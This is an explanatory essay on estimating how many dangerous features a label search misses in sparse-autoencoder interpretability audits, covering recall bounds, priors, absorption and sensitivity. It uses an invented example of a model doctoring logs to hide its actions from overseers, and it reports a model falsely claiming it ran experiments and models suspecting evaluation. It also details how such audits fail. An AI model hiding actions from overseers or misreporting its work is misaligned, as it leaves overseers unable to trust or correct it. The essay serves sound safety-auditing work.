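# Estimating how many dangerous features a label search misses in a language model

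## How a label search works and where it can miss a feature

A large language model produces text by passing numbers through many layers of computation. For every token of its input (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a long list of numbers, and these lists make up the model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, can break this activity into components called *features*. Each feature is a direction in the activity that tends to be active when a particular concept is present, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. One model can yield millions of features, too many for people to study one by one, so a second language model writes a short description of each, called its *label*, and people search the labels.

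A safety auditor can search the labels for deception, weapons or sabotage, whether by keyword, by similarity of meaning or with a language model as judge, and then examine the features that this *label search* returns. A feature is *dangerous* if a careful reviewer who examined it would find that it meets the audit's written criteria. An auditor who finds forty dangerous features this way can't tell from those forty alone whether the search missed none or four hundred. Statistical methods can put a limit on the number missed, under assumptions, but what that limit means depends on how the search works and at which steps it can miss features.

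### The hope of a complete list

The goal behind such searches is called *enumerative safety*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on extracting features, describes it as explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. The paper presents this goal as an ambitious dream rather than a plan, and credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues (2022).

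Completeness matters because the auditor wants to make a negative claim. One example proves that a model has a feature for deception, but to prove that it has none, or that none contributes to some behaviour, the auditor must have looked at every feature.

Even a complete list would not settle whether a model is safe. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features for lying, power-seeking and bioweapons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They also warned against reading much into the existence of these features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model that can discuss crime has to represent crime somehow. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter on the site of the French Center for AI Safety, goes further and locates the risk in high-level behaviours, which a search for individual risky components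 can overlook. This is a fair objection to treating a clean list as proof that a model is safe, but it leaves open the narrower question of how many features on the list meet the criteria and escaped the search.

### From internal activity to labels

A neuron, one of the individual units in a model's layers, often stands for several unrelated things, so a list of neurons would be simpler to make than a list of features but harder to search. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), also from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works if few concepts are present at once. Bricken and colleagues saw no way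 to search or list a model's internal states without first splitting them into parts that people can understand separately.

The splitting begins with a recording. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and store the activity at one chosen place inside it. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite the activity as a sum of a few active features out of a very large set. If x is the list of numbers at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

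x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. Each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active and is never negative, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the sum of the squared error of the approximation and a penalty on activity, λ·(f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x)). The penalty drives most of the activations to exactly zero, which makes the result sparse. The n features together are the *dictionary*.

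Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activity from a 512-neuron layer in a one-layer model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

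After training a dictionary, researchers run text through the model again and keep the passages on which each feature is most active. A language model reads some of these passages and writes the label. Templeton and colleagues tested this procedure on 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote an explanation for each and then used it to predict activity on held-out text. Its predictions were much more accurate for features than for neurons. This is good evidence that features are the better unit to label, but neurons are a weak baseline, and an auditor cannot tell from the comparison what share of labels are wrong.

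The search comes next. A person or another model then reviews each returned feature by reading the passages that activate it and applying the audit's criteria.

### Five places to lose a feature

In an invented example, a model represents the idea of tampering with logs so that its overseers cannot reconstruct what it did, and a feature for this idea counts as dangerous under the audit's criteria.

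The dictionary may contain no feature for a dangerous concept. An autoencoder learns from the text that researchers feed through the model, and a concept that seldom appears there adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to give it a direction of its own. Templeton and colleagues looked for features matching chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that common ones usually had a feature and rare ones usually did not. They estimated that a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest dictionary nominally had 34 million features, but about 65% were dead, meaning inactive on all of 10 million test tokens, which left around 12 million live ones. Passages about an AI system doctoring its own logs are presumably rare in ordinary text, so the dictionary may have no feature for them.

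Even if the feature exists, its label can be missing, because the auditor lacked the resources to label everything, or wrong. For example, the passages that activate the feature most strongly might all come from forums for system administrators, and the labelling model might reasonably write "commands for clearing log files on Linux servers". That label describes the passages accurately but leaves out the concept that made the feature worth finding. The usual checks do little to catch this kind of error. Templeton and colleagues could show that when their example features were strongly active, the concept in the label was present in the text. They had more difficulty establishing the reverse, that a feature is reliably active on text that fits its label, partly because a feature may represent something more specific than its top passages reveal.

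A search can miss a feature even when its label is accurate. For example, a keyword search for "tamper", "sabotage" and "deceive" would not find a feature labeled "erasing traces after unauthorized access". Similarity search handles synonyms better, and a language model that reads each label against the written criteria does better still, but it takes more computation. Both of these methods produce scores, so the searcher has to choose a cut-off.

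An audit that reviews only features rated 5 out of 5 would miss the log-tampering feature if the judge gave it a 4. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models (models that score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores), used this kind of threshold. The researchers took the features whose activity differed most between the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each one for relevance to safety, and kept those that scored 5, the maximum. The strict threshold did little harm there because they wanted to collect clear examples of safety features. An auditor who uses the same rule to claim that a model has no other dangerous features must also account for the features that scored 4 and those that were never rated.

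Finally, the search may find the feature but the reviewer may judge it harmless. For example, a reviewer who reaches the feature as hit 380 of 500 might open its top passages, see twenty exchanges about disk space and mark it as routine server maintenance.

These losses compound. If each of the five steps keeps 90% of the dangerous concepts that reach it, the audit finds only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them, even though each step loses just 10%. Fixing one step also does not recover what the others lose. Lowering the cut-off recovers features that scored 4, but not a feature whose label is about Linux commands, and rewording the query cannot return a feature that the autoencoder never learned.

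### Recall and precision

Two ratios describe how well a search does. *Recall* is the share of all dangerous features that the search finds. *Precision* is the share of returned features that are dangerous. With invented counts for a dictionary of a million labelled features:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Passed over | 80 | 999,420 | 999,500 |
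| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 120/500, or 24%, and recall is 120/200, or 60%. If the reviewers then wrongly dismiss 12 of the 120, the audit finds 108 dangerous features, and its overall recall is 54%.

An auditor who reviews every hit can fill in the top row and calculate precision, subject to the reviewers' mistakes. Calculating recall also requires the 80 in the second row, which the auditor doesn't know because nobody examined the *passed-over features*. Overall accuracy is not a substitute for recall, because nearly all the features in the dictionary are harmless and easy to pass over correctly. This search classifies 99.95% of the features correctly but misses two in every five dangerous ones. Only about one in 12,500 of the passed-over features is dangerous, so checking a few hundred of them would probably turn up none.

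All of these figures concern recall over the dictionary, which is usually higher than recall over everything the model represents. Suppose the model represents 50 dangerous concepts, the dictionary has features for 30 of them, and the search finds 18. Counted by concept, recall is 60% over the dictionary and 36% over the model. The table leaves out the 20 concepts without a feature, and even a perfect search of the labels would not find them.

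A dictionary of features probably leaves out some of what the model represents. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although the model could list them all. Their features also left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, and the dictionary covered a single layer, so it may lack features the model represents in other layers. No one can directly measure how complete a dictionary is. Templeton and colleagues said they had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a proxy.

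The number of missed features also depends on the size of the dictionary, because features split as dictionaries grow. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponded to two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. If that concept had been dangerous, missing it would have meant missing one, two or eleven features, depending on which dictionary the auditor used. A count of missed features is therefore meaningful only if the dictionary is named.

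### How developers look for features in practice

A search can also start from a concept instead of a label. To find out which concepts had features, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each, and a human rater judged whether the label specifically named the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part. The standard was strict enough that "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed, while the same label with "especially" in place of "such as" would just have passed.

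This procedure avoids one of the five losses, because no query has to match one label among millions, but it adds others. The auditor must already have the concept in mind, the prompt must evoke it at the last token, and the procedure misses any feature ranked below the top five. For log tampering, a prompt like "The agent deleted the audit log so that nobody would find out" could easily fill the top five with features for log files, secrecy and the past tense.

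The same team also explored features by comparing their directions. The features closest in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature concerned Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were somewhat further away. An auditor could use the same method to list the neighbours of a known dangerous feature, and the list would include neighbours with bad labels. However, the method needs a known dangerous feature to start from, and it would miss a dangerous feature that has no dangerous neighbours.

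Anthropic has used features in the tests it reports in its system cards for new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it listed sparse autoencoder features among several interpretability methods that it tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it trained an autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*. It then selected features by gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each feature's activity would change a given output. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "avoiding suspicion". This method starts with something the model did and traces it back to the features that contributed to it. It is well suited to explaining an incident, but it can't find a dangerous feature that was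 inactive in every episode studied.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. It describes the model's activity at one token in words, so there is no dictionary to search. Anthropic had already used it on Claude Opus 5 in July. An investigator based on Claude used the tool to search transcripts for places where the internal activity differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed the groups. In one coding session, the model wrote that its second strategy had won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the tool's output at those tokens described an invented experiment.

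The interpretability section of that card doesn't estimate what the investigation missed, and it is hard to see how it could have. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, and they were included because behavioural monitoring had flagged them as concerning. This excluded transcripts in which the model behaved unremarkably but showed internal signs of trouble. The descriptions are also open to doubt. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the network writing them can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report.

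Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that interpretability was again part of the evidence when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Both configurations said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict. Auditors therefore have to rely more on evidence from inside the model, and those who offer a feature search as part of that evidence will need to estimate its recall, the share of dangerous features it finds.

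## What a confidence bound on missed features says

In a hypothetical audit, a dictionary holds 10 million labelled features. A label search returns 5,000 of them, and reviewers examine them all and confirm that 40 are dangerous. Nobody has examined the other 9,995,000. The auditor wants to make a claim about those, which could concern the search's recall, the number of dangerous features it missed, or the chance that it missed any.

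### Recall, the number missed and the chance of any miss

With 40 confirmed features and a recall of R, the search missed about 40 × (1 − R)/R features. That is about 2 at a recall of 95%, 10 at 80%, 40 at 50% and 360 at 10%.

The share of the dictionary that a search misses is as poor a guide to recall as overall accuracy is. Even 360 missed features would be only 0.0036% of the dictionary. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives an example in which 1% of all items are relevant and missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, yet recall could be as low as 50%.

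The chance that a search misses at least one dangerous feature depends on how many there are. Suppose the search finds each one with probability R, independently of the others, so its expected recall is R. It then finds all N of them with probability R^N. With 20 dangerous features and R at 95%, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The search misses exactly one with probability 38% and two or more with probability 26%, so it is more likely than not to miss at least one. If there is just one dangerous feature, a search with an expected recall of 80% has an 80% chance of finding everything, which is better than the 36% chance above.

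An auditor can use recall to compare two search methods. But to claim that a search missed no dangerous features, the auditor needs the probability that it missed at least one, and making that probability small is much harder than achieving high recall.

### The bound from a test without a miss

The auditor can estimate recall by running the search on targets whose right answers are already known and counting how many it finds. If it finds all of them, the natural estimate is 100%, but that isn't useful because a mediocre search can also find every target in a small test.

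The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934, comes from asking how mediocre. A search with recall r finds all n targets with probability rⁿ. If r is 95% and n is 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and it is smaller for any lower r. A search with a recall of 95% or less would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time. The auditor rules out every value of r that would make a perfect score this unlikely, and the lowest remaining value is the bound:

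lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 95.0% for n = 59 and 99.0% for n = 299. The number of targets needed to support a recall of r is ln(0.05)/ln(r), rounded up. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari get the same 59 and 299 for the mirror-image problem of sampling the items that a search left out. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes a common practice in nuclear engineering of running a reactor simulation 59 times to get a limit on its results at 95% confidence.

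The 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence, but other levels can be chosen. Supporting a recall of at least 95% takes 45 targets at 90% confidence and 90 targets at 99% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula for early clinical trials because the popular shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, works only at 95% confidence.

If the search misses some targets, the principle is the same. The bound is the value of r at which the chance of doing at least this well is exactly 5%. For x targets found out of n, *RubricWorld* (2026) gives it as the 5% point of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, which any statistics package can compute, and notes that the beta distribution here is only a way to do the calculation and not a prior belief. One miss is expensive. With 58 found out of 59, the bound falls from 95.0% to 92.2%.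 An auditor who expects a miss should plan for a longer test:

| Recall to support at 95% confidence | Targets needed, none missed | Targets needed, one missed | Chance of missing none of 20 features at this recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 12% |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 36% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 98% |

Small tests can still be useful when a lower bound on recall is enough. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) includes a table for lawyers reviewing documents, in which finding 14 out of 14 relevant items supports a recall of at least 80%, as does finding 21 out of 22 or 28 out of 30. Estimating recall to within five percentage points either way takes about 385 relevant items, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021). When the true rate is very close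 to zero or one, the exact method needs an exceedingly large sample to give a useful bound, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the method's main limitations.

The textbook alternative, a normal approximation, fails after a perfect score. Its margin of error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share found and n is the number of trials, so when p is 1 the auditor would report a recall of 100% with a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for any language-model evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and describes the exact interval as reliable but often wider than necessary. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets out the proof that the exact bound is right with at least the stated probability for every number of trials and every true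 rate. The bound errs on the cautious side because the number of successes has to be a whole number.

"95% confidence" describes the procedure. If auditors ran many such tests and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct. This does not mean that this particular search has a 95% probability of exceeding 95% recall. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) derive the same bound for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, and they state that it is neither a probability for the unknown rate nor a prediction that no errors will occur.

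### From recall to missed features

In the invented audit, the auditor has to allow for chance both in the test, where the search found all 59 targets, and in the search itself, which found 40 dangerous features. Dividing 40 by the 95% recall bound from the test gives about 2 missed features, but it leaves out chance in the search. To allow for both, the auditor can split the 5% error allowance in half. At 97.5% confidence, 59 out of 59 supports a recall of at least 93.9%. If recall is that high and the dictionary contains 47 or more dangerous features, the search would find 40 or fewer of them less than 2.5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the dictionary contains at most 46 dangerous features and that the search missed at most 6.

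For a 95% chance of missing none of 20 dangerous features, a search needs recall of 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.74%. To show recall at least that high with 95% confidence, the search has to find all of 1,169 test targets, about twenty times as many as in the original test. The number of targets needed grows in proportion to the number of dangerous features, at a little over 58 per feature. The invented audit has at least 40 dangerous features, so it would need at least 2,337 targets. The auditor can't know the exact number without knowing how many dangerous features there are.

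That calculation also uses 95% in two different ways. One is the chance that the search finds every dangerous feature if its recall is 99.74%, and the other is the confidence that its recall is at least that high. "We are 95% sure that nothing was missed" merges the two and is a stronger claim than the test supports.

The 36% chance of missing none of 20 features is a lower bound. A search that found all 59 targets might have a recall of 99.9%, which would make that chance 98%. Fifty-nine targets are too few to distinguish a recall of 99.9% from one of 95%.

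### Several stages in a row

Sometimes it is practical to test the stages of an audit only one at a time. Take three: labelling, search and review. The overall recall is

P(adequate label) × P(returned, given an adequate label) × P(confirmed, given an adequate label and returned)

If each factor is at least 95%, the product is at least 0.95³, or about 86%. This is a slight underestimate, since a feature with a bad label sometimes turns up in the search anyway.

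If the bound for each of three stages has 95% confidence, all three may hold together as little as 85% of the time, because their 5% chances of error can add up. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor allows each stage a third of the 5%, or about 1.67%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the standard form of this correction, which raises the limit on a miss rate after n trials without a miss from about 3.0/n to ln(3/0.05)/n, or about 4.1/n. Each stage then needs 80 targets instead of 59 to reach the same limit.

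The conditions in the product are easy to get wrong. The search rate must be measured on dangerous features with adequate labels, using the labelling model's own wording rather than tidier labels written by the auditor. The review rate must be measured on dangerous features that passed both the labelling and search stages. Reviewers who recognise 95% of textbook examples may do much worse on the borderline ones that a broad search returns, and using the 95% figure in the product would then overstate the result.

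It is better to follow targets from the first stage to the last where possible. If 80 targets go through all three stages and all are confirmed, the auditor can treat the pipeline as a single search and apply the bound once, which gives 0.05^(1/80), or 96.3%. Analysing the same 80 successes stage by stage gives a bound of only 86%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make this comparison for several detectors working side by side. They recommend reporting the direct bound and using the stage-by-stage version as a diagnostic to see where the losses occur. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also applies the exact bound directly to whole missions carried out by chains of AI agents.

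### A probability in place of a bound

Developers and regulators will often want to know the probability that the model still contains a dangerous feature, which a confidence bound doesn't give. Bayesian statistics can supply this probability but requires a *prior*, the set of probabilities that the auditor assigned, before the search, to the possible numbers of dangerous features.

The prior matters most when the search finds nothing. Suppose the auditor looked for a feature about one particular pathogen, the dictionary contains either one such feature or none, and recall is 95%. If the prior probability that the feature exists is p, then after a search that finds nothing, the probability that it exists and was missed is 0.05p/(0.05p + 1 − p). This is 0.6% for a p of 10%, 4.8% for 50% and 31% for 90%. The results differ only because of the prior, and a developer and a critic of that developer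 are unlikely to choose the same one.

Finding 40 features gives the auditor more evidence about the total. For every possible total N, the auditor multiplies the prior probability of N by the chance of finding exactly 40 out of N, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability that the search missed nothing is the rescaled value for N = 40.

| Prior on the total number of dangerous features | Chance of at least one miss, recall 95% | Chance of at least one miss, recall 99% |
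|---|---|---|
| Each further feature half as likely as the last | 65% | 19% |
| Each further feature 10% less likely than the last | 85% | 31% |
| Every total equally likely | 88% | 34% |
| Close to 100 (Poisson distribution with mean 100) | 99% | 63% |

The two middle priors represent very different beliefs but give nearly the same answer. The outer two change it a lot, but they are hard to maintain after finding 40 features. The top one gave a total of 40 or more a probability below one in a trillion. Someone who was sure the total was roughly 100 and then found 40 should doubt the recall figure before accepting the 99%.

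Biologists who count dead birds under wind turbines have the same problem, since searchers overlook some carcasses and scavengers take others. *Estimating Wind-Turbine Caused Bird and Bat Fatality when Zero Carcasses are Observed* computes an upper limit for the true number of deaths from the number found, the detection probability and a prior. The choice of prior clearly affected the limit when the detection probability was below about 0.15 and hardly mattered above about 0.45. In the invented audit, too, the prior matters little when the search is strong, but the result depends mostly on it when the search is weak. At a recall of 95%, the upper 95% limit on the total is 43 under the prior in the top row and 45 if every total is equally likely. At a recall of 15%, the expected number of missed features is about 30 under the first prior and 232 under the second.

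The calculations so far treat recall as known, but the auditor has only tested it. The auditor can put a prior on recall as well. If every value of recall was equally likely beforehand, then after 59 finds out of 59 the probability that the search also finds all of 20 dangerous features is 60/80, or 75%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%, and gives 86%. The exact bound gave a minimum of only 36%. The Bayesian figures are higher because they average over all the recalls that could have produced a perfect score, while the bound uses the lowest recall that the test did not rule out. Both methods are valid, but a report that gives the 75% should also state the prior.

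### What every bound assumes

All the figures above, Bayesian or not, depend on four assumptions: the targets are as easy to find as the real dangerous features, the search finds or misses each one independently, the judgments are correct, and the auditor finalized the search before the test.

The bound depends most on the assumption about the targets, *exchangeability*, which is also the hardest to check. The 40 confirmed features, for instance, are convenient but unsuitable targets because the search has already found them, so its recall on them is 100% whatever it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rule out such tests because relevant items that a reviewer saw only through the search do not represent relevant items in general. For milder mismatches, Mandap and colleagues show that an error rate established on the targets can rise by at most δ, the largest gap between the probabilities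 that the targets and the real cases assign to any event. If δ is 0.10, a recall of 95% on the targets could fall to 85% on the real features. A small sample of real cases is not enough to justify a value for δ.

Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the auditor writes 60 targets by phrasing each of 12 concepts in five ways, and the search finds either all five versions of a concept or none. The test then has only 12 independent results, so a perfect score supports a recall of 78%, rather than the 95% that 60 independent targets would support. Mandap and colleagues mention shared authorship and prompts with a common origin as causes of such dependence. Dependence among the dangerous features themselves also matters, but it lowers the chance of any miss. At 95% recall, a search that finds either all 20 features or none has a 95% chance of missing none, compared with 36% if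 the features were independent, but when it fails it misses all 20.

Wrong judgments can make the bound too high or too low. If the scorer credits the search with one target that it missed, the auditor reports 95.0% where the evidence supports 92.2%. If one of the 59 targets doesn't meet the criteria and the search ignores it, the reported bound is too low by the same amount. Lewis and colleagues raised this problem about a rule that stops a document review only once it has found every target, because a single coding error can then have large consequences.

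Finally, the auditor must settle the search and the length of the test before seeing any results. If the auditor rewords a query because it missed target 17 and then scores the new query on the same targets, the bound is invalid, because those targets helped shape the query. The new query needs fresh targets. Even fresh targets are not enough if the auditor keeps trying new searches and reports only the one that succeeds. A search with a recall of exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of a perfect score on 59 targets, but if ten such searches are each tested on their own targets, there is a 39% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Extending a test after seeing the results also makes a false pass more likely. If an auditor plans for 59 targets but adds 34 more after one miss, to reach the 93 in the table, a search with a recall of 95% has a 7.5% chance of passing, which is more than the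 5% that the stated confidence allows.

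## Dangerous concepts that have no single feature

The bounds above cover only the dangerous features in one dictionary, so they leave out any dangerous concept that has no feature there. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe an ideal dictionary that would have no such gaps because its features match concepts one to one. A dictionary with too few features leaves concepts out or mixes several in one feature, while one with too many has duplicates or features that are never active. Each available measurement covers one kind of departure from this ideal.

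### Concepts expressed by several features

Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still express it through two others, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". A dangerous concept can be split across several features in the same way. In the log-tampering case, features for deleting files, for audit records and for hiding things from a manager might all be active at once. A reviewer would correctly mark each of them as harmless, since each is also active on plenty of innocent text. The dictionary would then contain no dangerous feature for log tampering, so the search would not have missed one.

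Templeton and colleagues use the New York example to answer worries about missing features. They point out that the reconstructed activity can still hold information about a concept that has no feature of its own. This helps an auditor who already suspects log tampering, because they can collect texts with and without it and train a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activity.

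It doesn't help a label search, which reads labels one at a time, because none of the three labels describes the combination. Searching combinations is impractical because the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs, before counting triples. A probe avoids this problem only for concepts the auditor thought of in advance, while a label search is appealing partly because it can turn up others. Probes can also be hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues built simple ones from a few examples each and could not interpret any of them from the texts that activated them.

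A concept's feature can also split into narrower ones, as the San Francisco feature did in larger dictionaries. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features for words beginning with L in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One was active on lowercase letters and the other on capitals. They consider this splitting mostly harmless because both parts are easy to identify, but for an auditor it is harmless only if the search finds all the parts. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a feature that was active on many kinds of errors in code, but they suspected other features represented other kinds.

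### Absorption into narrower features

The main finding of Chanin and colleagues is a less visible problem, in which a narrow feature absorbs part of a broad feature's role. They studied whether features track the first letter of a word, where the right answer is known for every word. One feature appeared to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active and so contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" feature, deleting the feature no longer significantly affected the model's answer.

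The cause is the penalty on activity. Take a broad concept and a narrow one that never occurs without it, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If each has its own feature with an activation of 1, the activations add up to 2 whenever the narrow concept is present. If the narrow feature's direction also includes the broad concept, that feature can reproduce the same activity alone, with an activation of 1 (or about 1.41 if every direction must have length one). The approximation is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove this using a number δ that runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The average penalty from the two features is proportional to

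P(both concepts) × (2 − δ) + P(broad concept only)

which falls as δ rises. They also built an artificial dataset in which the broad concept was present in 25% of samples and the narrow one in 5%. Full absorption lowers the expression from 0.30 to 0.25 there, and the autoencoder they trained did learn the absorbed arrangement. When they let the narrow concept occur without the broad one 5% of the time, absorption was only partial: on samples with both concepts, the broad feature's activation was 0.67 instead of 1.

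Doctoring logs to mislead an overseer is a narrow concept within the broad concept of deception. A feature labelled "clearing log files" could represent this deception, even though its label doesn't suggest it, while the feature labelled "deception" stays inactive.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. More training does not remove absorption. For one set of 64,000-feature dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the absorption score rose from 2.6% after 5 million training tokens to 12% after 500 million. Google trained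 its latest dictionaries with a Matryoshka loss, which requires smaller sets of features nested inside the dictionary to work on their own. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes this as a documented way to reduce absorption, but does not claim that it eliminates it.

### How reliably features respond to their own concepts

Absorption is one reason a feature can be inactive on text that seems to match it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such failures regardless of cause. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote 10 new texts with the same properties. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. They left labels out of the prompt so that a bad label could not lower the score. In early trials, adding labels made the new texts less likely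 to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features are active. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including the Matryoshka design, which is meant to scale better.

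Some features with good labels still had low sensitivity. In one dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the features studied had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use the label to predict very accurately which texts would activate the feature. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the texts that resembled their own examples, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. If the 6% rate held among the 40 dangerous features in the hypothetical audit, two or three of them would be inactive on at least half of such texts.

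Most of the failures seem to be genuine rather than the result of GPT-4.1-mini writing poor matches. Human judges compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature, and rated only one failed text unrelated. A few failures may be due to the format, since they were more common when the relevant words came near the start of a text, where the model has little context. This may explain three of the eight well-labelled features with a sensitivity of zero.

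The study's selection of features is a more serious limitation for an auditor. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and any that often became inactive when they shortened its passages. These rules excluded 51% of the features examined at the 65,000 size and 79% at a million, so the averages describe common and fairly simple features. A feature for an AI system doctoring its own logs would probably fail the first rule. The study does not measure whether rare features do better or worse.

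Suppose a dictionary does have a feature labelled "harmful requests", with a sensitivity of 0.86. The search returns it, the reviewer confirms it, and the audit counts one dangerous feature present and one found. The feature would be inactive on about 140 of 1,000 new harmful requests similar to its own examples. The model may still recognise those 140 as harmful and refuse them, in which case something else represents the concept. That could be a narrower feature labelled "questions about household chemicals", a combination of features, or activity that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Recall would be 100% for this feature, although the search had found only part of the concept. The 0.86 also applies only to requests like the feature's examples, and sensitivity could be much lower for requests in another language or disguised as fiction.

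### Activity the autoencoder does not reproduce

The reply about New York City covers only the activity that an autoencoder reproduces. Newer dictionaries can explain more than 99% of the variance, compared with at least 65% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in 2024. However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. Language models often produce a few enormous values at particular tokens, largely regardless of the text's content. In the middle layers of the models studied, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. In the most extreme model, a dictionary that reproduced only that direction would explain 99.9% of the variance.

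If w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, and the dictionary reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained. Across the models tested, that unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. The dictionaries were small and trained on Wikipedia text, so larger ones may do better.

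The correction also matters for published dictionaries. For Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share, so a reported 10% overall would mean about 21% outside that direction. For the Qwen team's dictionaries, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the ratio was typically about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the most extreme tokens, as the Qwen team had done in training.

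The unexplained share also varies by layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Google's 2024 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found that it rose from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22 on the paper's test prompts. An auditor therefore needs the figure for the layer being searched, excluding any dominant direction.

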